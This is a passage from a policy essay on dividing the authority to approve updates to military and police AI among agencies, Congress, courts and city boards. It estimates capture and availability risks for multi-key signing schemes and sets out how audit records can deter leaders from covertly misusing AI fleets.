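| A civilian police board | A new police use, or an update that fails an outside test | The mayor appoints allies | The police chief installs a security repair and the board reviews it afterwards |

A second agency would be the most practical choice for military AI, because it could employ engineers who understand the models. It would have to be outside the Pentagon, whose leaders can quickly weaken an internal inspector. In May 2025, Secretary Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, roughly in half and allowed seven days for the change. War on the Rocks reports that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. A president could similarly weaken an agency elsewhere in the executive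 branch, though removing its power to sign updates would be harder if Congress had written that power into law.

An inspector who worked for Congress would be harder for the president to fire. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't give executive power to an official whom it can remove. Giving a congressional inspector a veto over every military update would probably violate that rule. The inspector could still keep a copy of each model, test it and warn Congress. Moving the inspector into the executive branch would avoid the problem but make the inspector easier to fire. President Trump fired the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general.

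Judges can decide whether a new use is lawful, even though they can't usefully examine weights. For example, a court could block an update that made patrol-car cameras search for people who had attended a protest. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves some secret surveillance in the United States, already has a procedure for emergencies. The attorney general can authorize surveillance immediately but must apply to the court within seven days. That court usually hears only the government's side, so a court for updates would need someone to argue against the government. A court for updates might also defer too readily to the government on military questions, as the appeals judges seemed inclined to do in Anthropic's case.

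City civilian boards would suit police AI better than a national agency in one respect, because someone who wanted to turn every city's cameras against political opponents would have to capture many boards. Oakland, California, already has a commission that advises the city council on surveillance technology, though it holds no key to that technology. Board members are often part-time volunteers, so they would need help from a testing laboratory. A city can also weaken its own oversight, as San Francisco did in 2024, when voters approved a measure that lets the police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for it to the city's legislators.

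A leader planning to misuse a fleet would have good reason to declare an emergency, so the emergency route for updates has to be narrow. It could allow a security repair or a model retrained to recognize a new decoy. It should never allow changes to the list of commanders, the signing keys, the area where drones may use force or the orders the model refuses. Those changes are rarely urgent, and a leader would need them to misuse the fleet.

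Requiring two keys also lets one absent or obstructive institution stop every repair. An alternative is to give keys to three institutions and accept any two. Suppose each institution independently has a 10 percent chance of capture and a 5 percent chance of being unavailable in an emergency.

| Keys needed | Chance that plotters capture enough keys | Chance that an urgent repair can't get enough signatures |
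| --- | --- | --- |
| One of one | 10% | 5% |
| Two of two | 1% | 9.75% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |

Requiring two of three institutions to approve an update looks like a good compromise, but only if the institutions are independent. If one president appoints all three heads, capturing two may be almost as likely as capturing one.

Dividing update authority also can't stop a leader from misusing the version already in the field. A commander could send drones against a crowd of protesters even if no one had tampered with their software. To prevent this, the drones' certified core would have to exclude the home country from their permitted area, and changing that area would have to require the second institution's key.

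### What controls on subordinates can still do

Controls meant for subordinates can make secret misuse by leaders harder, even if they can't prevent open misuse. A president could openly order a nuclear launch within minutes. Secretly changing the missile's software would take far longer and involve many more people, because the certifiers must have weeks of notice. A plotter who skipped certification would have to explain to technicians why they were being asked to install uncertified code.

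The plot would need help, or at least silence, from people in the program office, the developer, the verifier, the Safety Center and the command that operates the missile. If each person who knew had a 10 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others, a plot known to five people would have a 59 percent chance of staying secret (0.9⁵), and one known to 20 would have a 12 percent chance. The plotters' real odds could be much better, since the Malmstrom cheating showed that dozens of officers can keep the same secret. Leaders can also choose people they expect to be loyal, but each additional organization makes it harder to fill every necessary job with such people.

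Investigators could start with the records. The cross-check team keeps traceable records of changes, and the U.S. Air Force requires the verifier's final report to name the person responsible for each test procedure. A subordinate who falsified a result would leave evidence that could remain after the leader left office. The subordinate might not have immunity even if the leader did, though a president could offer a pardon for federal crimes.

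These effects are much weaker if leaders can change the rules, dismiss people who object and classify the evidence. They also weaken as automation reduces the number of people involved. If one official can order a model, have AI agents test it and send it to a fleet the same afternoon, almost nobody could disclose it. A copy of every update, with the names of those who approved it, should therefore go automatically to an institution that the official can't order to delete it.
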